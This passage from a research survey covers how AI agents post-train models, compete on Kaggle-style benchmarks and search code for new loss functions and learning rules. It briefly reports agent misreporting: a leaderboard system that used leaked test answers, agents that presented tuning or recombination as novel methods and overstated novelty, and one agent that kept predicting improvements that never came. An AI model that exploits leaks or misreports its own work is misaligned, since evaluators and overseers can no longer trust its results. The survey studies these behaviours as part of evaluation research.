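SFT was also often the right choice. If a base model can't produce a readable answer, GRPO has almost nothing to reward, while a few thousand examples of correct formatting fix the problem quickly. Much of the available improvement on PostTrainBench was in formatting, so an expert with ten hours would probably start with SFT too. A good expert might then go on to reinforcement learning, at least in mathematics, where the official models score 29.2% on AIME and the models Opus 4.6 trained averaged 5.0%.

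PostTrainBench's scoring encourages agents to look for data that resembles the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes training on test data, which is cheating, from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test involves to prepare a model for it. Training on the test task is legitimate, but it distorts comparisons between models. On PostTrainBench, it is all that agents are asked to do. Each model is scored on only one test, so thousands of similar exercises are more useful than a training method that would help across many tasks. If each model had to do well on several unannounced tests, downloading exercises for one of them would be much less useful.

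Rank and colleagues expect that better formatting and instruction-following can get agents to around 30%, and that going much higher will require learning from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods. The best agent in the ICML version is already close to 30%. Some of the systems built to raise scores further have focused on data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two of them. DataMaster organizes alternative datasets in a tree and searches through them, and ANDES uses reports on a model's failures to decide which examples to generate next. People designed both harnesses to work on data, so these systems provide little evidence about what an agent would choose to work on by itself.

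## What do agents change in competitions and research-problem suites?

Agents on PostTrainBench had to find their own training data, whereas in a data-science competition the organizers supply the data and judge only the predictions. Agents in these competitions build input features, choose ready-made models and combine their predictions, but they use a library's learning algorithms without changing them. In several research suites, the task is to develop a better method. Agents mostly tune or recombine methods they already know, often within a component that the suite's designers picked.

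### Seventy-five Kaggle competitions

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tests agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. An agent gets the contest's description and training data, one GPU and 24 hours. It submits a file of predictions for examples whose answers it can't see, and wins a medal if those predictions would have placed high enough among the original human entrants. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The agent may not write in answers from its own knowledge. It has to build a model that predicts them, but it may build that model in any way it likes.

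A much simplified entry for a contest on house prices could look like this:

```
X, T  = add_features(train), add_features(test)      # feature engineering
trees = LightGBM(rate=0.03).fit(X, price)            # model choice, settings
net   = NeuralNet(layers=3).fit(X, price)            # model choice, settings
save(0.6 * trees.predict(T) + 0.4 * net.predict(T))  # ensemble
```

Feature engineering means computing new inputs from the old ones, such as the floor area per room. The loss and the update rule are hidden inside the two calls to `fit`. The last line averages the two models' predictions, which helps when they make different mistakes. If k models have errors of equal variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

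```
error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)
```

Averaging four models removes 37.5% of the variance when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5, but only 7.5% when ρ is 0.9. Averaging four different kinds of model therefore usually helps more than averaging four models of one kind trained with different learning rates.

A new learning algorithm is unlikely to succeed under these conditions, because it would have to beat well-tested libraries on one particular dataset within a day, and human entrants mostly set the medal thresholds with similar libraries. Choosing a newer model is much easier. *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* points out that gold-medal entries in image contests from 2019 typically used older ResNet-family networks, and that a later network from the same family can now win a medal easily.

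In 2024 the best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the contests in *MLE-Bench*. GPT-4o in the same harness did about as well without a GPU (9.1%) as with one (8.7%), so few of its medals can have depended on training large networks. By February 2026, the top score on the leaderboard was 77.8%, from Disarray, a system that combines several language models. Its makers acknowledge that it used leaked test answers. Two systems built on Gemini 3 Pro shared the best score without known leakage, 61.3%.

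Using a leak can look like ordinary feature engineering. In a contest about requests for free pizza, one column names the giver, which reveals whether the request succeeded, so a model that uses it predicts perfectly. The maintainers list four contests where the supplied files reveal the answers. Those four can explain at most 5 points of the 16-point gap between the top two scores, so either Disarray also performs better without leaks or there are more leaks than the maintainers have listed.

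### One change at a time

The grader scores only an agent's predictions, so a medal doesn't show what the agent changed. The agent's harness gives some indication. In Toledo and colleagues' harness, AIRA-dojo, a language model works through a few operators. "Draft" writes a first script, "debug" repairs a broken one, "improve" modifies a working one, and "crossover" merges two. A hand-written memory operator selects which earlier results the model receives.

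AIDE's version of "improve" instructs the agent to make exactly one measurable change per step, and Toledo and colleagues give a feature, the architecture and the schedule as examples. This is good experimental practice, but it limits what the agent can change in one step. The successful Sokoban agents in AI4AI-Bench replaced the data, the supervision signal and the objective together, which an agent in AIDE could do only in a fresh draft.

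The operators mattered more than the search method. With AIDE's operators, more elaborate search methods did no better than always improving the best script so far. With that greedy search and DeepSeek R1 as the model, switching to a new set of operators raised the medal rate on the 22 easiest contests from 39.8% to 45.5%. The new operators prompt the model for simple ideas first and complex ones later, show it fewer past attempts, and encourage longer reasoning. We can't tell from the experiment which of these changes helped. The language model also matters. When *MARS* (2026) reran AIRA-dojo on the 15 hardest contests, the medal rate was 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

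All of these agents choose between scripts by a validation score. They split the training data into five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. The score is noisy, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favors lucky scripts. Among 100 equally good scripts, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above its true quality. Over AIDE's 24 hours, the medal rate estimated from validation scores kept rising, while the true medal rate leveled off and then fell slightly. Much of the late tuning evidently improved only the validation score.

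When Toledo and colleagues picked each run's final script by its test score, which agents would not normally see, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. That is an upper limit on what better selection could recover, since picking the highest test score also rewards scripts that were lucky on the test.

### Which models agents try first

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol Estapé and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 runs on MLE-bench from six language models. They recorded which kind of machine learning model each agent planned to train in its first drafts, up to five per run. They did not include data preparation or features.

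When OpenAI's o3 ran in AIDE, boosted trees and convolutional networks made up 70% of its first drafts on the 22 easiest contests. Boosted trees are series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and they work well on tables. Convolutional networks scan an image for local patterns. The tree library LightGBM and the image network EfficientNet alone accounted for 43% of the models. When the same language model ran in Toledo and colleagues' harness, it took nine models to reach that share, so the harness affects which models an agent uses in its first drafts.

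The mix of contests explains much of the 70%. Ten of the 22 contests involve images, four involve tables, and two involve sound recordings, which people usually turn into images first. An agent that always picked the standard model for each type of data would use one of the two families in 16 contests, or 73%.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured the variety of each agent's plans by entropy, the quantity from the film-review example. Agents with more varied plans won more medals. The stronger language models planned an average of 3.5 different kinds among their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the weaker ones. Strong models may simply be better at everything, so the researchers also tested the effect of variety directly. When they told agents based on DeepSeek R1 to come up with similar ideas, the medal rate fell by 6.9 points with one search method and 8.4 with the other.

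The experiment supports a causal effect, though probably a somewhat smaller one than it measured. The changed instructions also omitted the request for simple ideas first and advanced ones later, so some of the loss may come from less ambitious drafts. The helpful variety was in the choice among existing kinds of model, which is also what makes an ensemble work.

### What revision adds

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* reports 4,016 runs of one agent whose parts the researchers could switch on and off. All runs used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model and covered the 75 MLE-bench contests and 25 others that were open at the time or permanently open.

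| Version of the agent | MLE-bench score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, up to ten rounds of revision | 52.4 | |
| One round, no revision | 18.7 | −33.7 |
| No access to documentation or similar solutions | 41.2 | −11.2 |
| Several specialist agents instead of one | 44.1 | −8.3 |
| With a log of past experiments | 53.8 | +1.4 |
| With a written plan before the code | 53.1 | +0.7 |

Revision matters most by a wide margin. The paper's summary for general readers attributes the gain mostly to protection against the buggy first drafts that language models tend to write, so the gain doesn't show that agents used revision to find better methods. The scores fit that explanation, since going from one round to three adds 19.7 points and the next seven rounds together add 14.0. Much of what the agent changes in the early rounds is presumably code that doesn't run. The later gains could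 come from tuning, better features or further repairs, which the scores can't separate.

The log of past experiments made no significant difference, whereas Ning and colleagues' agents found far more improvements with a shared log than without one. The two results are compatible because a language model can easily read ten rounds at once, but not 200 trials by many agents.

Removing access to similar solutions lowered the score by 11.2 points, which suggests that some medals come from borrowing from them. MLE-bench forbids agents to view solutions online, so the baseline's 52.4% isn't comparable with the leaderboard.

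### Asking for a better method

Kaggle contests don't require new methods. MLGym, a suite from early 2025, came closer to requiring them by giving agents a working baseline to beat. Its 13 tasks, listed in *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), include classifying images, training a language model, navigating a maze and playing the prisoner's dilemma. MLGym's makers concluded that the models of the time usually beat the baselines by finding better hyperparameters and did not produce new algorithms. Those models are now old, and the conditions favored tuning, since a run took 30 minutes and cost about $1, according to Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan's *ResearchGym* (2026).

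Garikaparthi and colleagues' own suite gives agents more freedom. They took five papers that had won distinctions at 2025 conferences, kept each paper's code, data and older baselines, and removed the new method. The agent had to invent a method that beats the baselines. GPT-5 made three attempts at each problem, with 12 hours and $10 for each, and beat the best baseline in one of the 15 attempts.

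The researchers read the logs of more than 35 runs, including follow-up experiments, and compared the ideas behind them. Agents did change how models learn, but they kept making the same change. One problem was continual learning, in which a network has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined LoRA adapters with a penalty on changing important weights. One common form of the penalty is

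```
L′ = L + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²
```

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the earlier classes, Fᵢ estimates how much those classes depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The new term changes the training objective, but it is a well-known technique, and the agents kept presenting it under new names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA.

On another problem, adapting an image-and-text search system to unfamiliar queries, every method minimized the entropy of the system's answers. This reverses the sign of the entropy term in the film-review example, so training rewards confident answers. Garikaparthi and colleagues think agents often took their idea from the baselines in the supplied code. On a problem about splitting scientific text into tokens, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and built a new dataset, whereas the agents wrote pattern-matching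 rules to keep chemical names whole.

In the successful run, the task was to show which moments in a time series, such as a heart recording, led a trained classifier to its decision. The usual approach traces the predicted class's score back to the input. The agent instead traced the margin between classes, averaged the result over noisy copies of the input, and smoothed it over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues consider this method novel. It scored 0.589 on the main measure, compared with 0.463 for the withheld method from the conference paper. The agent's best idea did not change a loss or an update rule, since the classifier was already trained.

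The success was also limited to one of the task's two measures, which differ in what replaces the moments that the explanation marks as important. The agent beat the best baseline by 31% on one measure, but on the other it scored 0.525 against the baseline's 0.573, a loss of 8%. The reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of these two changes.

Better ideas alone would not have made the other runs succeed. When the researchers told the agent the core idea of the withheld method, it still failed to beat the baselines. On the continual learning problem, it implemented the idea faithfully but reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with the baseline's 86.8%. On a reinforcement learning problem, the component meant to generate extra training data never produced any, and the agent kept predicting that results would improve. Claude Code and Codex, with newer models, had similar difficulties.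 An agent that can't get a new loss to work has good reason to return to tuning the learning rate, and Garikaparthi and colleagues list a drift into tuning among the recurring failures, even where poor results called for a change of objective.

### Suites that choose the target

Other suites specify which method the agent should improve. *FML-bench* (2025) has eight tasks on basic research problems and criticizes MLE-bench for rewarding data pipelines and correctly formatted submissions. In the later *FML-bench* (2026), one task is to improve ERM (empirical risk minimization), which trains a network to minimize the average loss, as the film-review script does. The images are handwritten digits whose color is a useful clue during training but misleading in the test. A network trained with ERM learns to rely on the color, so a new loss or a change to the data is an obvious thing to try. Another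 task is to improve iCaRL, a continual learning method that keeps 2,000 old examples to reuse in later training.

The 2026 study compares agents by how they search. The AI Scientist proposes a batch of ideas and pursues each in turn, without carrying lessons from one to the next. Its successor searches a tree of attempts and keeps a journal across the branches. These differences affect how many directions an agent explores, but every direction starts from the method in the instructions.

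RE-Bench, which METR built in 2024, sets still narrower goals. One task is to speed up a piece of GPU code, and another is to build a language model without division or exponentiation. Garikaparthi and colleagues list runs of 8 to 32 hours and a cost of about $123 in their comparison. An agent that works only on systems code in the GPU task is following instructions, so its edits are weak evidence of what it would choose to work on.

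*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) leaves agents the least choice about what to change. It uses 19 successive records from the modded-nanogpt contest. The agent gets the training script of one record and has to reproduce the speedup of the next, with or without a hint, which ranges from pseudocode to a paper-style description. The human improvements range from new algorithms to better use of the hardware. A full hint specifies the change, so the agent decides only how to write it. Agents in mid-2025 struggled even with full hints, but by March 2026 agents had contributed to four of the contest's own records.

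### One component at a time

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these suites, deliberately restricts what the agent can change. In each of its 140 tasks, which cover 12 areas of machine learning, the agent has to improve one component, such as an optimizer, a loss or a block of a network, and can edit only the code for that component. It sees the full code of at least three human methods, including the strongest that the researchers could reproduce, and may test its work three times before it submits.

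Agents cannot change most shared settings, such as batch size and training length. They may change settings that belong to the method, such as the learning-rate schedule when the task is to design an optimizer, as in AlgoPerf. A limit on the number of weights keeps agents from winning with a bigger network. When Lyu and colleagues removed the limit, some agents used bigger networks and beat the best human methods.

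On each measure the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50, and each task tests the submission in at least three settings. These are the averages over the 12 areas:

| Submission | First test | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Best human method | | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

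The best human method averages less than 50 because different methods do best on different measures. An agent that submitted that method unchanged would have scored about 42.6, more than any agent in the table. The instruction to invent something lowered these agents' scores, much as bold edits often did in AI4AI-Bench. The scoring makes the loss larger because it takes the geometric mean over the settings, so a submission that beats every human method in two settings and only equals the worst in the third gets 0 for the task. Opus 4.6 still beat the human methods on average in two areas, robotics and optimization. The models date from early 2026, and there are stronger ones now.

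Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they were given and described the result as new. Opus 4.6 tended to tune methods carefully rather than redesign them. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but overstated their novelty. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus mostly searched for hyperparameters and called it method discovery. Tuning is an odd strategy when each task allows only three tests, which suggests that agents tune by default rather than in response to the rules.

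Lyu and colleagues also checked the copying with a statistic. For each submission they measured how much its code resembles each human method (sᵢ) and averaged the human scores (βᵢ) with those weights:

```
q = Σ sᵢ βᵢ / Σ sᵢ
```

Agents whose code resembled better methods got better scores, and the link was significant within each of the three weakest models. The result fits the experts' impression, but pooling different tasks weakens it as evidence. On tasks where all the human methods score close to the best one, q is high whichever method the agent copies, and any reasonable submission will probably score well too.

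### Whose choice is it?

A tally of the components that agents edit in MLS-Bench would mostly reproduce its task list. If 13 of the 140 tasks concern optimization and theory, about 9% of the edits will too. The suites differ in how much they leave open:

| Suite | Fixed by the designers | Open to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Data, measure | Features, models, training, ensembles |
| ResearchGym | Problem, data, measure | The method |
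| FML-bench | The method to start from | How to improve it |
| MLS-Bench | The component, most shared settings | New mechanism, recombination or tuning |
| NanoGPT speedrun with a hint | The change itself | How to write the code |

An agent asked to "improve this optimizer" can write a new update rule or change the value of an existing constant. MLS-Bench, which names the component to improve, makes this choice easier to study than an open task, where agents often tune the learning rate and add a new loss in the same patch. When Lyu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's instruction to innovate with one to optimize the engineering, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same, while the other models, now free to tune, scored higher.

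To learn what an agent would choose to change, researchers have to let it change any part of the project, as Chi and colleagues did in AI4AI-Bench. Lyu and colleagues tried a smaller version of this by letting agents edit more of the code. The agents often changed code unrelated to the task, and their scores fell.

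## When does code search produce a new loss function or learning rule?

Evolutionary code search has produced several new loss functions and learning rules, each time after people gave it that piece of code to rewrite and a program to score the result. Such searches can usually edit only the part of the code that people chose, and MLS-Bench similarly restricts which component an agent may edit. The new rules mostly combine known ideas and add constants and schedules, though a few contain a term or step that the starting code lacked.

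### How the search works

The method began with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model changed short pieces of code to raise a single score. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, puts the size of one such search at two million programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extended the method to whole files and longer programs, and can work toward several scores at once. In outline, the loop is this:

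```
archive = [starting_program]
repeat:
    parent = choose(archive)                     # good programs more often
    others = sample(archive)                     # examples to borrow from
    child  = language_model(parent, others)      # rewrite
    if too_similar(child, archive): continue
    score  = evaluate(child)                     # run it
    archive.add(child, score)                    # drop a weak one when full
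```

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe an open-source system of this kind. One of its methods for choosing a parent gives each program a weight:

```
weight = sigmoid(λ × (score − median score)) / (1 + number of children)
```

The sigmoid turns a score far below the median into a number near 0 and a score far above it into a number near 1, and λ sets how sharp the transition is. A program with the median score and no children has a weight of 0.5, while an excellent program with four children has a weight of at most 0.2. The search therefore moves on from its best program after a few attempts to improve it.

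The language model is given the parent program, its score and a few other programs from the archive. It then edits some lines, rewrites the program in full, or merges the parent with a second program. Markers in the file show which code it may not change. ShinkaEvolve compares each new program with those it already has, and if one is nearly identical, a language model judges whether the difference is worth testing. The archive is split into islands, separate populations that only occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Unlike autoresearch, a search with an archive can keep a mediocre program long enough for a later edit to make it good.

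### Two loss functions

An early case is DiscoPOP, from 2024. Lu, Holt and colleagues showed a language model earlier losses for preference training with their scores, and asked it to write better ones. Let u measure how much more strongly the model in training favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than it did at the start. DPO, the standard method, and DiscoPOP, the best of the new losses, are then

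```
DPO      = log(1 + exp(−βu))
DiscoPOP = (1 − w) × log(1 + exp(−βu)) + w × exp(−βu)
w        = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))
```

Both parts of DiscoPOP are standard loss functions. When u is very negative, w is close to 0 and DiscoPOP is almost the same as DPO. As u rises, the exponential part dominates. The language model contributed the gradual switch between the two parts, so DiscoPOP is a new combination of existing loss functions.

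Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve on a loss for mixture-of-experts models. These replace each large block of a network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few favorites, and the other experts learn little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss to the ordinary one. The evolved version, with N for the number of experts, is

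```
balance = average over layers of  N × Σᵢ fᵢ Pᵢ
        + 0.1 × average over layers of  s × Σᵢ max(0, τ − fᵢ)

s = 0.5 + (1 − H(P) / log N)          τ = 0.064 / N
```

Here fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The first line is the established loss that the search started from, and it discourages the router from concentrating on a few experts. The second line is new and adds a penalty for any expert whose share falls below the floor τ. The multiplier s, which depends on the entropy H, makes the penalty up to three times as strong when the router concentrates on a few experts.

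The search ran for only 30 iterations, because scoring each candidate meant training a language model. That model had 556 million weights and 64 experts per layer, with eight active for each token, and trained on 2 billion tokens. The score added the model's loss on text to a measure of how unevenly the router used the experts. Lange and colleagues then tested the winning candidate in a model with 2.7 billion weights, trained on almost 30 billion tokens, at three strengths of the balancing loss. They report that it consistently beat the established loss, and by more at higher strengths, but they show the size of the gain only in plots.

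This result is hard to explain from the printed formula. With 64 experts, τ is 0.001, so the new term affects only experts with less than 0.1% of the selections, when an even share would be 1.6%. If one expert in every layer is never selected and the rest are selected equally often, the established loss is 0.016 above its value at perfect balance, while the new term adds 0.00005, about 300 times less. The selection shares are also counts, which gradients normally can't pass through. If that holds here, the new term acts only through s, by pushing the router to spread its probabilities when an expert is selected too rarely. Such a small term seems unlikely to produce a consistent gain, unless the code computes it differently from the formula.

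The floor is a new part of the loss, not a new value for an existing constant. It is much less clear whether the floor caused the better scores.

### Learning rules for games with hidden information

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, applied AlphaEvolve to two algorithms that learn to play games like poker, in which players can't see each other's cards. In these experiments, both algorithms used tables of numbers instead of a neural network, and they learned entirely through the rule for updating those tables.

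Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) plays a game against itself many times. At each decision it works out how much better every action would have done than the mix of actions it played. It adds this difference, the regret, to a running total, and then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals:

```
total[a]      = total[a] + regret[a]
probability[a] = max(total[a], 0) / Σ max(total, 0)
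```

If the totals are 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, CFR raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. Its strategy can swing back and forth from round to round, so the algorithm returns the average strategy over the rounds.

The score is exploitability, the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best reply to everyone else. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly for small games, so the scores contain no noise.

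Li and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve three functions to rewrite: one that adds up regrets, one that turns the totals into probabilities, and one that averages the strategies. The search scored each program by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four small games. It produced VAD-CFR, a long program with 16 named constants. Among other things, VAD-CFR tracks how volatile the regrets are, adjusts several exponents to match, and increases positive regrets by 10%.

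Li and colleagues removed the program's parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the typical exploitability after each removal as a multiple of the full program's, converted from their logarithmic scores.

| Removed from VAD-CFR | Four training games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before averaging | 180,000 | 100 |
| Separate discount for negative totals | 16,000 | 12 |
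| Prediction of the next regret | 11,000,000 | 8.0 |
| Boost for positive regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| Volatility tracking | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Everything except the first three | 6.3 | 0.76 |

The last row is a simplified algorithm that the researchers call WOP-CFR. It does worse than the full program on the training games and better on the unseen ones, which suggests that much of the evolved machinery was fitted to the four training games. In round t, WOP-CFR does this:

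```
total[a]       = d × total[a] + regret[a]
probability[a] ∝ max(0, d × total[a] + regret[a] / (1 + t/100)) ^ 1.5
average        : skip the first 500 rounds, then weight round t by t²

d = t^k / (t^k + 1),   with k = 1.5 if total[a] ≥ 0, otherwise −0.1
```

The first line reduces the weight of old regrets, and the second uses the latest regret as a forecast of the next one. Both ideas come from older versions of CFR. Discounted CFR already treated positive and negative regret totals differently, and predictive CFR+ used a forecast. Only the combination and its specific numbers are new.

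With an exponent of −0.1, the multiplier falls only from 0.50 in the first round to 0.33 in the thousandth, though Li and colleagues call the exponent extreme and write that it makes the multiplier decay rapidly toward zero. Old negative totals do fade within a few rounds, because the multiplier is applied to them every round, but an exponent of 0 would also make them fade quickly, by halving them each round. The delay of 500 rounds looks fitted to the length of the test. If the algorithm were stopped after 400 rounds, it would not have averaged anything yet.

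VAD-CFR still had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games against seven established methods. The search never used 14 of the 18, so VAD-CFR must have come first on at least 11 unseen games. Eleven of the 14 unseen games are versions of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice, the same three families as the training games, so this is mainly evidence that the rule carries over to other versions of familiar games. WOP-CFR's advantage over VAD-CFR is probably a little overstated, because the researchers could see results on the unseen games when they explained which parts to keep.

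The second algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), builds a set of strategies for each player. It records how the strategies do against each other, chooses a mix of them, and adds the best reply to that mix. In rock-paper-scissors, a set that starts with rock would add paper, then scissors. AlphaEvolve rewrote the function that chooses the mix, starting from one that gave every strategy the same weight. It produced one version for growing the set and another for the final result.

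The evolved program, SHOR-PSRO, chose the mix using a form of regret matching, the rule that CFR uses to pick actions. It blended this with a pull toward the single best strategy, and reduced the pull, the randomness and a bonus for diversity on a schedule as the team grew. Removing either the blend or the schedules lowered exploitability on unseen games by about 4%. The researchers' simplified version, PM-PSRO, subtracts the average payoff from each strategy's payoff and applies ordinary regret matching to the result, using more steps for larger teams. Its exploitability on unseen games was about 13% lower than the evolved program's. Both versions ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12.

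In both cases, the search found a useful core but added constants and schedules to it, which people had to separate out. Li and colleagues accept this and recommend using the method to generate proposals that a researcher then tests and simplifies.

### Sixty-three variants of GRPO

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied code search to language-model training by evolving the reinforcement learning method GRPO. Its system, POISE, had Gemini 3 Pro propose and write changes to the loss, the method for comparing answers, and the penalties that keep training stable. POISE used each variant to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights on 5,000 problems. The learning rate, batch size and length of training stayed fixed, so the search couldn't improve its score by tuning them.

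The best of POISE's 63 variants raised the overall score from GRPO's 47.8 to 52.5. This score is an average that gives extra weight to two AIME competitions with 30 questions each. Given 32 attempts at each question, the variant solved five more questions than GRPO in one competition and one more in the other. Those six questions account for 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained. POISE used the same score to choose which variants to develop, so the best result out of 63 may partly reflect luck on these tests. About three in five variants scored no better than GRPO.

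The formulas raise a further doubt about one of the main steps toward the winner. Xia and colleagues credit much of the gain to "analytic-variance scaling", which replaces the number that GRPO divides by. With μ for the average reward in a group of answers, the two versions are

```
GRPO:     √( average of (r − μ)² )
evolved:  √( average of r²  −  μ² )
```

Both formulas compute the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is right, with rewards of 1 and 0, both give 0.33. The evolved version also sets a minimum for the divisor, but a minimum below 0.33 would never matter for groups of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. The variant that introduced this step also had a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a smaller bonus for unsure ones. Xia and colleagues warn that the variant's gain comes from several coordinated changes, and judging by these formulas, the other changes probably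 produced most of it.

The winning variant then added a step that does change the rule. In an ordinary group, unreadable answers pull the average down, so a readable but wrong answer can score above average and be rewarded. The evolved rule calculates the average from readable answers only and gives unreadable ones a fixed penalty. This changes which answers training encourages, which no setting in the original code could have done, though a human engineer might well have thought of it too.

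POISE's history also contains some evidence for keeping weak programs. A greedy search would have dropped the winner's ancestor, which scored 44.2, well below GRPO. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent that produced the best later descendant was not the highest-scoring of the three selected. If parents' scores were unrelated to how well their descendants did, we would expect about 14. A high score is therefore only a weak sign of a promising parent.

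### Asking for an unfamiliar rule

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) let a language model write the whole loss for a reinforcement learning agent, along with any extra networks it needed. They kept the main network and its optimizer fixed. To push the search away from known designs, they banned several standard mechanisms, including the split between a part that acts and a part that judges the actions, and the training of an estimate of future reward on its own later estimates.

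The researchers tested each candidate rule in five training runs on each of five simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or making a two-legged figure run. One generation of candidates took about 30 hours on four GPUs. GPT-5.2 produced the best rules, and the researchers dropped the rules from Claude 4.5 Opus because those scored much lower.

One of the two winners learns a model of its surroundings, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the network to imitate the plans. The agents that solved Sokoban in AI4AI-Bench similarly trained a model to copy a solver. The other winner trains the network directly through short imagined runs. Both do more than change the settings of a standard algorithm, but Sygkounas and colleagues describe them as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update.

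On five unseen tasks, each winner beat the best of the standard algorithms on one, tied on one and lost on three. The researchers had also tuned each winner's constants after the search, using ranges suggested by a language model, and they report the best results after this tuning. The score used the best performance in each training run, so it did little to favor stable rules, and in many tasks performance later fell.

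The ban may have done little harm. When the researchers added a learned estimate of future reward back to the first winner, its best performance dropped on all three reported tasks, although its results became more consistent.

Searches for optimizers sometimes allow less change in the form of the rule. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) expresses each update rule as a weighted combination of familiar operations on gradients and their running averages. Such a search can find an unusual mixture, but it can't add an operation that its designers left out. The paper reports gains over Adam on image tasks from a rule that uses the signs of gradients, as Lion does, with an aggressive schedule. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) cautions that optimizers found on small tasks may not work as well in full-scale language-model training, where the gradients and hardware limits are different.

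### Why the search reaches the learning rule

The systems described so far could hardly avoid changing a learning rule, since it was the code they had to work on.

| Search | Code to rewrite | Score during the search | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Load-balancing loss | Text loss and imbalance of a small model | A floor for each expert's share |
| Li and colleagues, CFR | Regret totals, choice of action, averaging | Exploitability on four small games | Combination, constants, schedules |
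| Li and colleagues, PSRO | Choice of mix | Exploitability on four small games | Payoffs compared with their average |
| Xia and colleagues | GRPO's loss and comparison of answers | Six mathematics tests | Unreadable answers left out of the average |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | The whole reinforcement learning loss | Best reward on five simulated tasks | Planning combined with imitation |

The same methods produce different kinds of programs when people give them different code. AlphaEvolve has written hardware kernels and a scheduling heuristic, and ShinkaEvolve has designed agent harnesses. The earlier systems Eureka and REvolve evolved reward functions because that is what their developers asked for. So these results are good evidence that language models can write working learning rules, but poor evidence that an agent would choose to work on one.

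Restricting which code an agent can change does not prevent tuning, either. An agent that cannot change the run settings can still tune constants inside the learning rule. Li and colleagues fixed everything outside three functions, and the search put 16 constants inside them.

Instructions also affect which rules the search produces. When Xia and colleagues asked for shorter answers without a loss of accuracy, four of ten new variants gave shorter answers and scored higher than GRPO. The best variant cut the average answer from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7. This variant rewards brevity only among correct answers, and more strongly on questions the model usually gets right.

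Code search also needs a fast scorer, which puts learning rules at a disadvantage. Checking a mathematical construction can take seconds, but a fair test of a loss needs a training run. FunSearch could try two million programs on one problem, while ShinkaEvolve tried 30 versions of its loss and POISE tried 63 versions of GRPO. With so few attempts, the language model's first proposals matter far more than later selection among them.

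### Does evolution do better than asking again?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods to test how much the evolutionary mechanisms add. One method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. Neither method favors high-scoring programs as parents for new ones.

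Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, and sampling in batches did so on six. Sampling in batches also beat AIDE on six of ten Kaggle contests. What people put into the search mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of 26 circles in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, the search lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

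Lange and colleagues reported that their method for choosing parent programs beat always starting from the original program, and illustrated this with circle packing. Circle packing is also one of the problems on which Gideoni and colleagues found independent sampling worse than ShinkaEvolve. The two results are compatible if selection helps on some problems, particularly those where a solution needs many small refinements, and adds little on others.

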